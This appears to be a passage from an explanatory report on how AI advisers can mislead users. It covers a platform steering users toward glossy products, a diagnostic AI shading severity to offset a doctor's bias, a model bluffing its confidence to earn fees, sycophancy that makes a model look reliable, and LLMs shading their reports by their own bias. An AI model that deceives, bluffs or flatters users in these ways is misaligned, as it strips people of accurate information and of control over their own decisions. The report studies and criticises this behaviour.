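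All this assumes that the merchant responds to each flag as though it were the last. Even a Bayesian merchant, if she knew that the marketplace was learning from her, could gain by refusing to act on any flag that was not certain. The system would estimate her $\alpha$ at 0.44 and flag only fraudulent orders, which would raise the share she gets right from 90% to 100%. She loses nothing by ignoring a flag that is right half the time, and little by ignoring somewhat better ones, so a patient user has good reason to appear stubborn.

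### Products that look better than they are

Underreaction cannot make advice harmful to the merchant because she knows how the marketplace chooses what to flag. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a user who lacks this knowledge. A platform repeatedly offers her one of several products, each of which is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). She learns about a product by using it. Only bad products produce bad news, and they all do so eventually. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning their flaws stay hidden for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues mention mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and easy early success.

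The platform charges a price equal to the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good, and she accepts. She knows that some products are glossy and allows for this in her estimate, but she does not realise that the platform can use data on similar users to predict which products will be glossy for her.

Suppose she thinks each of two products has a 50% chance of being good, and that half of all bad products are glossy. The platform knows that the first is not glossy, which raises its chance of being good to two thirds, and that the second is glossy and therefore bad. She would initially pay 0.50 for either. If gloss lasts a long time, the platform offers her the second. No bad news arrives, so her estimate climbs towards 0.67 and the price climbs with it, although the product is worth nothing. The first product might produce bad news at any time and end the sales. If gloss wears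 off quickly, she will soon discover that the second product is bad, so the platform earns more by steering her to the first.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform and the user both gain from the platform's data if gloss fades quickly enough. If gloss lasts long enough, the platform gains, the user loses, and their combined welfare falls. The theorems do not cover the cases in between.

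A wider choice of products can leave the user worse off when gloss is long-lasting, provided that her initial estimates are similar across products and there are already enough products. The platform needs only one glossy product, and in the example each product has a 25% chance of being glossy. The chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten.

A user who understood what the platform knew could learn from its offer. She would normally expect to see the product she rates most highly, so a different offer would make her ask why. In a footnote to the 2024 manuscript, Acemoglu and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which she treats any such substitution as a sign of manipulation. She then won't pay for the substitute, so the platform cannot use its extra information.

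This protects her where gloss lasts, but it also blocks substitutions that would have helped her where gloss fades quickly. The footnote describes only one equilibrium, so there may be better ones. A user who knew that gloss fades quickly would have some reason to welcome a substitution.

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, treats a product's gloss fading quickly as equivalent to users discovering and correcting their misunderstanding. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether manipulation can persist once users get used to platforms with this much data. The harm in their model therefore depends on users being slow to learn about both the product and the platform.

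### One message or several

An adviser in regular contact with a user can spread its evidence over several messages. Azrieli and Das (2026) show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that this often helps the adviser when the user underreacts to each message as it arrives. It never helps with a Bayesian user, because a single message could have the same effect as the whole sequence.

Suppose the merchant moves only halfway to the belief a Bayesian would reach. A first message marks the 100 fraudulent orders and 43 honest ones as suspicious. Of these, 70% are fraudulent, but she believes only 40% are. A second message confirms as suspicious the 100 fraudulent orders and 19 of the 43 honest ones. A Bayesian starting from 40% would now believe 60%, so she moves to 50% and acts. She checks 119 orders, compared with 111 after a single message.

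The system can also return to the 857 orders it has cleared. They are all honest, but she still thinks 5% are fraudulent, and another message can get her to check about two of them. A single message could never get her to check an order that was certainly honest.

Repetition also works on users who would not act on a single message. If a merchant's belief moves only 30% of the way toward certainty when she sees proof of fraud, one message raises it from 10% to 37%, and she does nothing. When the system repeats the proof, her belief rises to 56% and she checks the order, so here the second message helps her as well.

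*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) shows that, under some regularity conditions, the timing of messages makes no difference to the adviser if and only if the user's updating rule is divisible, meaning that she ends up with the same belief whether messages arrive together or one by one. For example, a user might take the square root of the strength of all evidence. She would treat a warning that is 81 times as common for fraudulent orders as for honest ones as 9 to 1 evidence of fraud. She would treat two separate warnings of strength 9 as 3 to 1 each, which also combine to 9 to 1.

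Base-rate neglect is not divisible. Suppose that each time the merchant updates, she takes the square root of her prior odds but reads the new evidence correctly. Her initial odds of fraud are 1 to 9. After a message with no information, they become 1 to 3, so her belief rises from 10% to 25%. It then takes less real evidence to convince her of fraud. The table applies these rules to the fraud example and shows the best the marketplace can achieve.

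| Merchant | Checks after one message | Checks after two | Right after one | Right after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 20.0% | 20.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Takes the square root of the evidence | 11.1% | 11.1% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Moves halfway | 11.1% | 12.2% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Takes the square root of the prior odds | 40.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% |

A second message makes little difference to the merchant who moves halfway, but an empty message followed by a weak warning leads the merchant who neglects base rates to check most orders and get more than half of them wrong. That figure depends on a very literal reading of the formula. Real people probably don't forget how rare fraud is a little more each time they receive an empty message.

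Azrieli and Das show that the adviser's power over the users in their model stays limited however many messages it sends. That limit does not hold for a user with correlation neglect, who treats copies of the same evidence as independent. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of fraudulent orders and 40% of honest ones. Seen once, it is weak evidence of fraud, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1. If the system presents it in six forms that the merchant takes for separate findings, she treats the ratio as more than 11 to 1 and checks 42% of all orders, most of them honest. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy and colleagues that, with enough such messages, an adviser can get almost exactly the outcome it wants. Waiting to read all the messages together would not protect this user, because she would still think they came from different sources.

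## Reputation and the loss of trust over repeated advice

Over many rounds of advice, a user forms an opinion of the adviser as well as of each report. Swaminathan and Danks, who described the diagnostic AI that learned to understate severity to a doctor fond of surgery, also suggest how the doctor might lose trust in it. At first she doesn't notice the understatement, so her trust is unaffected. But she performs fewer interesting operations than she hoped and pushes harder for them, so the system understates severity even more. Eventually the feedback loop becomes so extreme that she works out what the system is doing. She may then feel betrayed and ignore it altogether, or learn to game it, as people do when they change their behaviour to get better results from a recommender system.

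Swaminathan and Danks argue for this sequence but do not test it. They cite research on human teams in which trust was lower when members compensated more for each other, but those members compensated openly. Experiments support the first step, since most people miss distortions that nobody points out. The escalation rests mainly on theory, such as the game in which the bank and the lenient loan manager take turns. The closest evidence is Minozzi and Woon's experiment, but its senders were people competing with each other. Researchers who study the last two steps tend to tell participants that something is wrong with the advice instead of letting them discover it.

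### Few people notice by themselves

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, slightly more often than people working alone (65%). Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

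After ten practice tasks without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, which is no better than guessing among three options. Most of them thought the AI's confidence scores were accurate. The groups trusted the AI about equally, but over the next 30 tasks its advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with calibrated scores, 7.2 with inflated ones and 6.5 with understated ones. Participants could compare the AI only with their own guesses, so judging its calibration was harder for them than for a loan manager who eventually sees repayments.

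An adviser may even increase a user's trust by shading its advice towards her own view. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants were more confident in a model's competence and integrity when it was sycophantic.

### What people do after a warning

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to push a harmful idea. For instance, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked each manipulative reply for them, and they could click to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim.

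Without warnings, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's idea on a 100-point scale. With warnings, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Their trust in the chatbot's good intentions was 3.5 on a seven-point scale with warnings, compared with 5.0 without. The warnings reduced people's willingness to act on the advice by about half a standard deviation, and their ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations. Participants challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and offered no resistance in 40%.

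These warnings were better than a real user could expect, because the software read the tactics directly from the chatbot's own plan. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to detect the tactics from the conversation alone, its answers hardly agreed with those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

A vaguer warning had much less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. Participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their conduct as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

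Both banners slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made people a little less inclined to use it again. Neither detectably changed how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. A third banner, which only identified the chatbot as an AI, had no detectable effect on any outcome.

The two explicit banners may have helped a little, despite the null result. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would not matter. They tested each banner on two outcomes, and only one of the four confidence intervals rules out a benefit of that size.

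One plausible reason the experiments differ is that Smith and colleagues told people what the chatbot was pushing and where. Someone who knows only that a chatbot "may" agree too readily can't tell how much to discount a particular reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the banners did not change.

Participants in these experiments never learn, as the doctor does, that an AI has skewed its advice to offset their bias. They could react more mildly to that news, especially if they shared the AI's goal, or more angrily, because it implies a criticism of them.

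### An agent that earns a fee for each task

A user learns about an adviser gradually, by seeing how its advice turns out. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this with an AI agent that offers to do tasks and reports how confident it is. The user might be a software engineer with two feature requests, one after the other. She can do each task herself, which always works but takes effort she values at 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. A completed task is worth 1 to her. Doing it herself leaves her with 0.50, so delegating is better only if the agent is more than 60% likely to succeed.

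The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it. It has an 85% chance of succeeding at an easy task and a 15% chance at a hard one. It reports either high or low confidence and earns the fee even if it fails. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. Agents also differ in ability. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and the others find only 20% easy. The engineer doesn't know whether the agent is honest or able, and she sees whether it succeeds only on tasks she delegates.

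In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it always reports high confidence. A high report then comes either from an easy task or from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. Arghal and colleagues call the odds between these two possibilities the trust index. When the engineer's beliefs about honesty and ability are independent, as they are at the start, it equals

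$$\Psi=\frac{\bar\theta}{(1-h)(1-\bar\theta)}$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the chance that a task is easy for the agent and $h$ is the chance that the agent is honest. She delegates after a high report if the index is above

$$\Psi^*=\frac{0.60-0.15}{0.85-0.60}=1.8$$

Suppose she thinks half of all agents are honest and half are able. Of 100 tasks, 50 will be easy, and strategic agents will bluff on about 25 of the 50 hard ones. The index is $50/25=2$, so she trusts high reports. If she thought only 40% of agents were honest, there would be 30 bluffs, the index would fall to 1.67, and she would do every task herself. Honest agents would lose the work too, although their high reports are right 85% of the time.

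### Why honest reporting unravels

Reputation gives a strategic agent some reason to be honest in the first round, but not enough. If every agent reported honestly, the engineer would know that high confidence always meant an easy task. She would blame any failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent could then report high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

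If the user expects strategic agents to bluff, failures damage their reputation. The table follows from Arghal and colleagues' model when she starts with a 50% belief in both honesty and ability and expects strategic agents to bluff about every hard task.

| First round | Chance agent is honest | Chance agent is able | Does she trust a high report next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High report, success | 46% | 75% | Yes |
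| High report, failure | 13% | 36% | No |
| Low report | 100% | 20% | Yes |

A success makes the agent look more able but slightly less honest, because strategic agents send more high reports. A low report makes the agent look honest but suggests low ability. An agent who sends one loses the first fee but is trusted when the second is at stake.

If the agent bluffs about a hard task, it earns the first fee but has an 85% chance of failing and losing the second. It bluffs about every hard task if the first fee is worth more to it than 85% of the second. A more patient agent bluffs about 65% of them in this example. If the engineer starts out 90% sure of both the agent's honesty and its ability, then after a failure she still thinks it is 75% likely to be honest, and she keeps delegating. A strategic agent can then bluff about every hard task, however patient it is.

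An agent might also under-report by expressing low confidence on an easy task. This benefits the agent only if the engineer takes low confidence to be at least as good a sign as high confidence. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest ones. Under-reporting therefore requires the engineer to believe that fewer than half of all agents are honest. Even then, strategic agents also bluff about some of their hard tasks.

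The engineer has no cognitive bias. She follows Bayes' rule, and the agent adapts its reports to her beliefs about the agent. The Confidence Game therefore explains how an adviser can lose trust without trying to correct a user's errors, but it does not cover the doctor who favours surgery.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 OpenAI model. They described the game, the user's beliefs and the true chance of success, and asked for a report. Across 4,000 trials, with 25 combinations of beliefs and four levels of patience, the model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of hard ones, which it would probably fail according to the odds in the prompt.

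The prompt described the model as a strategic agent that should maximise its fees, so the result shows how the model responds to an incentive, not how often it would bluff without those instructions. The bluffing rate also varied with the prompt's wording, ranging from 62% to 86% across four other versions.

In situations where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will bluff about every hard task, the model bluffed only 72% of the time. Its stated expectations explain much of the gap. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a high report when she was certain to accept, and it cited a risk of losing her trust even where one failure could not cause that.

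In a further test, the model answered mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and it was right 73% of the time. Inside the game, confidence rose to 86% and accuracy fell to 67%, for reasons that Arghal and colleagues could not identify. Confidence also predicted less well which answers were right. When the model's stated confidence was at least 90%, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

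To estimate how much users lose, Arghal and colleagues combined the measured bluffing rates with calculated responses from an ideal user; no people took part. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer carry, so even a sophisticated user could not recover it. These figures assume that strategic agents always claim high confidence in the second round, which the experiment did not measure.

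In the earlier example with 100 tasks, understanding the agent helps the engineer little because she can't tell which reports are bluffs. With honest reports, she delegates the 50 easy tasks and gains 0.25 on each compared with doing it herself, or 12.5 in total. If strategic agents bluff on about 56% of their 25 hard tasks, she also delegates 14 hard tasks and loses 0.45 on each, which cuts her total gain to 6.2. A sophisticated engineer knows that 14 of the 64 high reports are bluffs, but tasks with high reports still have an average success rate of 70%, so she delegates all 64 and loses as much as a user who takes every report at face value.

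### Looking as reliable as advertised

Cheng and Reshidi study a different threat to an adviser's reputation. A company advertises its model's performance on a subject such as graduate mathematics, but the model may be less reliable on the topic a user asks about. The user doesn't know whether it is, so she judges by the answers. The company wants each answer to look as if it came from a model as reliable as advertised, because a user who becomes convinced that the model is less reliable will leave.

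Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 500 units and the model's data point to 700. If the model were as reliable as advertised, it would give its data 97% of the weight and report 694. On this topic, it should give its data only 30% of the weight, so its best estimate is 560. Reliable models give answers further from what the user expects, so the company can make its model look better by moving the answer further from 500, whereas a sycophantic model would move it closer.

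The manager may check an answer, which in the model means learning the truth. With $t$ for the model's best estimate, $r$ for the answer it gives and $\alpha$ for the chance that she checks that answer, the company's expected loss of reputation is

$$D(\text{answers}\,\|\,\text{advertised})+D_0\,E[\alpha]+\frac{1}{2v_H}E\big[\alpha\,(r-t)^2\big]$$

The first term measures how far the overall pattern of answers differs from that of a model as reliable as advertised, and it matters even if she never checks. The second is the loss of trust from being less reliable. Even honest answers from the weaker model tend to be further from the truth, so it loses $D_0$ on average each time she checks. The third is the loss from distortion. Moving an answer away from the best estimate makes a check more damaging. The constant $v_H$ is the uncertainty that a model as reliable as advertised would still have,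 so distortion does more damage when the company has advertised high reliability.

If she checks all answers equally often, the second term is the same whatever the company does. It therefore balances the first against the third and always exaggerates:

| How often she checks | Answer when the best estimate is 560 |
|---|---|
| Never | 608 |
| A quarter of the time | 571 |
| Always | 564 |
| Rarely near 500, up to a quarter of the time further away | Below 560 |

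Even constant checking does not make the model honest, because the third term depends on the square of the distortion. A very small exaggeration therefore carries almost no penalty when she checks it, but it still makes the model look a little better.

The last row shows how sycophancy can arise. If she checks surprising answers more often, the second term favours answers close to what she already believes. Cheng and Reshidi prove that when this difference in checking is large enough, the best policy moves some answers towards her view. In this example, where her own forecasts are typically off by about 100 units, the policy does this for about 85% of the adviser's estimates. If the best estimate is more than about 77 units from 500, the policy exaggerates instead, because the chance of a check has stopped rising.

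Some distortion always benefits the model, whatever the manager's checking habits. But sycophancy fades if the model is almost as reliable as advertised, and also if it has almost no information about the topic. In the second case, its honest estimates would all be so close to the manager's own view that they would reveal how little information it has, so it has to spread them out.

These results take the user's checking habits as given, but a user who cared only about accuracy would have reason to check surprising answers less often, since bold answers are more likely to come from the more reliable model. Checking them more makes sense if mistakes are more serious when answers are more surprising. For example, an employee might be blamed for an error only when she departs from the usual practice. Cheng and Reshidi give conditions under which such checking is rational, but they derive them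 for a model that reports truthfully. They do not show that the user would keep the same habits once the company had responded with sycophancy, so they do not establish a full equilibrium between the user and the company.

The company also commits to its policy, which the manager knows. If she knew she had the weaker model, she could undo the distortion and recover 560 from 571. But 571 could also be the undistorted estimate from a model as reliable as advertised. She has to allow for both possibilities, and the distortion makes them harder to tell apart.

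### Distrust that goes too far

Trust can fall because a user has understood the adviser correctly. The engineer who stops delegating after a failure is right to do so given what she can see, even though some of the agents she drops were honest but unlucky. Similarly, a user who corrects for a chatbot's known bias towards her views takes its words less literally but loses nothing by it. In other cases, trust falls so far that the user would do better to rely on the advice more.

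Arghal and colleagues give an example in which the engineer knows exactly how strategic agents report but underestimates the agents' ability, and so trusts their reports too little. She believes that half of all agents are honest and half are able, when in fact they are all strategic and all able. They are worth hiring despite their bluffs because they find 80% of tasks easy, but she stops delegating after a failure or a low report in the first round, which happens 30.5% of the time. Her average second-round payoff is 0.58, compared with 0.61 for a face-value user, who goes on accepting every high report.

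People also seem to extend their distrust to parts of the advice that nobody has distorted. In a second experiment with the city photographs, Li and colleagues told participants at the start whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI could now say what was wrong with its confidence, although this mostly shows that they remembered what they had read. They trusted its confidence scores less, which was reasonable, but they also trusted its answers less than people with the calibrated AI did, even though all three versions were right 70% of the time.

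Participants trusted the underconfident AI's answers less than the calibrated AI's, with average ratings of 4.4 and 5.0, even though they had just read that it was right more often than it claimed. That information should have raised their trust if it had any effect. Participants with the overconfident AI had also learned that its scores were wrong, but they did not make good use of the correction. They accepted fewer wrong answers than in the first experiment but rejected more correct ones, and the advice improved their accuracy by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the earlier 7.2.

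Distrust may also spread to other advisers. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted AI assistants in general less by the end, whether or not they had seen warnings during the chat. Some of that loss of trust may be justified, since they had learned how easily someone can set up a chatbot to manipulate them. The experiment cannot show whether they later rejected good advice elsewhere.

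Excessive distrust is hard to correct when a user sees results only from advice she follows. The engineer who underestimates her agents does the work herself and never finds out that they would usually have succeeded. She could learn this by delegating a few more tasks, but she has no reason to try while she thinks each one isn't worth the risk. The user's distrust also sustained itself in the game where honest AIs had stopped sending plain data, but that distrust was accurate.

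## Commitment to honest reporting, disclosure and its limits

The bank and its lenient loan manager would both gain if the bank could bind its system to honest reporting. In the example where she wants a decision 0.1 higher than the bank does, the bank's loss would be 0.01 if the system reported honestly and she believed it, compared with about 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium.

### What binding honesty is worth

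No reporting rule that the manager understands can bring the bank's loss below 0.01. She always adds 0.1 to her best estimate of the state, so the bank loses 0.01 plus the average squared error in her estimate. Honest reports reduce that error to zero, so the bank loses only 0.01.

The bank could do better only if she took shaded reports at face value. The system would then report 0.1 less than the state, she would add her 0.1, and the decision would be what the bank wants. Her loss would rise from zero to about 0.01, and the bank's would fall almost to zero, with a little remaining because the system cannot report below 0 for the lowest states. The bank therefore wants her to believe the reports, but if she does, it has a reason to shade them.

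Fear of discovery can partly replace a binding rule. Suppose the system will advise her on a fixed number of loans, and that once she catches it shading, the two sides revert to the two-interval equilibrium. If the system shades from the start, the bank loses almost nothing until she finds out and 0.041 per loan afterwards. If it is honest, the bank loses 0.01 per loan throughout. The bank does better with honesty only if she would discover the shading within the first three quarters of the loans. Loans can take years to fail, so the bank might expect shading to go undetected for longer. It could also stay honest at first and start shading near the end, when discovery would affect few remaining loans.

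Some advisers would lose money by committing to honesty. One is the adviser described earlier that earns a fee on every loan, with a manager who lends only if repayment is at least two-thirds likely. If 70 of every 100 applicants will repay, the manager lends to all 100 when she learns nothing about individual applicants, so honest labels would cut the adviser's fees from 100 to 70. If only 50 will repay, honest labels earn 50 fees, while the partly misleading labels from the earlier example earn 75.

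The retail chain, some of whose shop managers take reports at face value, has no reason to commit to honest reporting either, since exaggeration already brings the average stock to the level it wants. An honest report does not help the timid loan manager if she still reads 0.80 as 0.67. Honesty is best for the bank in the main example because the manager there reads reports correctly and both she and the bank want higher decisions in higher states.

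### Language models as advisers with a conflict of interest

A promise of honesty is useful only if the user can tell whether the adviser keeps it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that language models resemble advisers without commitment, because a model writes its message after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a rule that outsiders can verify.

The payoffs for the eight models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were highest when the decision was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12 above the receiver's ideal. Each model was given 200 states at each level of conflict, under several prompts. One prompt only stated the payoffs, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed accurate and honest communication. No people took part. The receiver was a statistical program that learned from past messages what each one implied about the state, so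 it stood in for a very well-informed user.

The models reported the state exactly when there was no conflict, and mostly reported the state plus their own bias when there was one. The table compares the informativeness of their messages with that of the best cheap-talk equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (a message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals everything).

| Bias | Best equilibrium | Language models |
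|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models added their bias even when the prompt stressed honesty, and switching to the payoff prompt made almost no difference. The paper's title, *Truthful AI Advisors*, therefore fits only for a receiver who knows the pattern and can subtract the bias.

Against this receiver, the models' typical loss with a bias of 0.12 was 0.016, close to the 0.014 they would have lost by reporting honestly. They would have lost 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. When a further prompt told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, their losses rose in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not show what the models would do when vague reports are to their advantage.

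It also leaves open whether the models worked out the equilibrium or remembered it, since the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. As a check, the researchers gave the models an impossibly large number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the correct intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages, depending on the bias. No other model did so more than 2% of the time.

One scoring error matters to anyone who wants to audit an AI adviser. In one condition, GPT-5.5 stated the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the scoring program classed the model as distinguishing only two levels because it treated interval numbers, such as the 7 in "Interval 7", as values on the same scale as the state. The researchers found the mistake by checking the text of the messages.

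### Two published promises

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that Claude should be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, and should avoid actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Askell and Carlsmith note in the web version, *Claude's constitution*, that anyone may read and reuse the full text.

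OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's Model Spec in October 2026, whose five core values include honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A system that estimates a repayment probability of 0.80 but reports 0.94 to offset a manager's timidity would not meet that standard.

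OpenAI also addresses the motive behind such corrections in the Spec, writing that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has made. Under this approach, the diagnostic AI would report a severity of 50 and tell the doctor that she tends to judge such patients sicker than they turn out to be.

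More broadly, an earlier version of OpenAI's Spec, reposted on the Chinese developer site CSDN, rules out using the company's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. According to Mowshowitz, the October revision did not change these "red-line" principles. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour. That promise would not cover a loan system that a bank built on an OpenAI model.

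Users can read these documents, but the documents describe intended behaviour, not the rule a model follows in practice. OpenAI said that its models do not yet fully meet the revised Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. Such tests can reveal a general tendency to mislead, but they could easily miss subtle slanting based on what a system has learned about a particular user.

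A user can run a rough check by asking the same question in separate conversations, expressing a different leaning each time, without letting the model draw on their history. If the answers differ, the model is responding to the user's leaning. The model may still slant its advice towards something the company wants from every user, even if the answers agree. Where outcomes become known, as with loan repayments, a long record of reports gives better evidence than any policy document.

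A company that publishes a promise has something to lose by breaking it. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. But a penalty for lying is weaker than a binding rule. In Kartik's model of lying costs, described earlier, the adviser almost always inflates its reports despite the penalty.

### When advisers disclose a conflict of interest

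If an adviser cannot bind itself to honesty, it might at least tell the user that it has a reason to mislead her. Regulators often require this of doctors, auditors and financial advisers. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that such disclosure can make matters worse.

The experiment had 147 students estimate the value of coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggestion for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from roughly a metre away. Estimators always earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator's answer was too high. In one group with this conflict, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money.

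Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation with the same title, gives the full figures. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Shared aim | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
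| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the average distance between suggestion and answer grew by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues offer two reasons for the extra exaggeration, but the experiment does not separate them. Advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and tried to offset this in advance, or they may have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned.

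The estimators' results are harder to interpret. With disclosure, their answers were almost exactly right on average, but individual answers were further from the truth because they varied more. People generally underestimated the jars' value, so some exaggeration brought the advice closer to the true value, and an estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further away. The fall in estimators' earnings also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p=0.052$).

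Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers with a disclosed conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they shared the estimator's aim, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict and $255,000 when they disclosed it. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, and discounting tended to make their answers more accurate. Cain nevertheless reports effects on payoffs similar to those in the coin experiment.

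People may discount advice too little because a number influences them even when they know they should ignore it. Cain describes a study in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high or low. The suggested figures strongly affected their answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

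Later experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge evidence that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the perverse effects, but argue that experiments with positive results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a stake in this debate as an author of the original finding, but the criticism is consistent with the chatbot results described earlier, in which precise labels on manipulative replies had large effects and a banner about possible sycophancy had little effect.

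An AI adviser could exaggerate more after disclosure if its firm kept training it on users' decisions. Users would start to discount its advice, and training would favour larger distortions to compensate. The adviser would not need to feel anything like guilt for this to happen. If the firm froze the system before adding the disclosure, it could not adapt to this discounting, and the only remaining problem would be that users discounted its advice too little.

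### Showing the raw and adjusted figures together

A disclosure that a report "may be adjusted" leaves the user to guess the size of the adjustment. The bank could instead show both the original estimate and the adjusted figure. For the timid manager, the screen might show an estimated repayment probability of 0.80, with a note that when shown 0.94 in the past, she has acted as if the probability were 0.80. She can then respond to 0.94 as she always has, or use 0.80 and correct her own reading of it. Labeling the two figures also reduces the risk that she and the system will both correct the same error.

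This display would not steer the lenient manager, who would take the raw 0.80, apply her own preference and choose 0.89. Showing both figures therefore preserves only corrections that the user is willing to accept.

Disclosure also depends on the first number being raw. A bank that wanted to influence the lenient manager could adjust the figure labelled "raw" as well, and she would be back in the original game despite the extra number. An outside auditor could check for this by comparing the displayed figure with the one the model computed, which is much easier than judging whether an adjustment was fair.

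Extra information can help a user decide when to overrule an algorithm. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in lending that varied whether evaluators could see the signals behind the algorithm's assessment. Overruling the algorithm improved decisions mainly when evaluators noticed that it contradicted itself, while disagreeing with it too much made decisions worse. Two different probabilities for one applicant could look like a contradiction, so the bank would have to explain clearly why they differ.

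### Coarser signals

An adviser can also influence a user who misreads numbers by showing her fewer of them. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing an exact score with a label that shows only whether the score is above a threshold. The user knows the threshold and the label is true, so she has no false figure to discover.

For example, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each score is the true probability of repayment, and the right decision is to approve everyone above 0.5. A sceptical manager starts with a belief of 0.4 and moves only halfway to the score she sees. She approves an applicant if her final belief is at least 0.5, which requires a score of at least 0.6, so she wrongly rejects applicants who score between 0.5 and 0.6.

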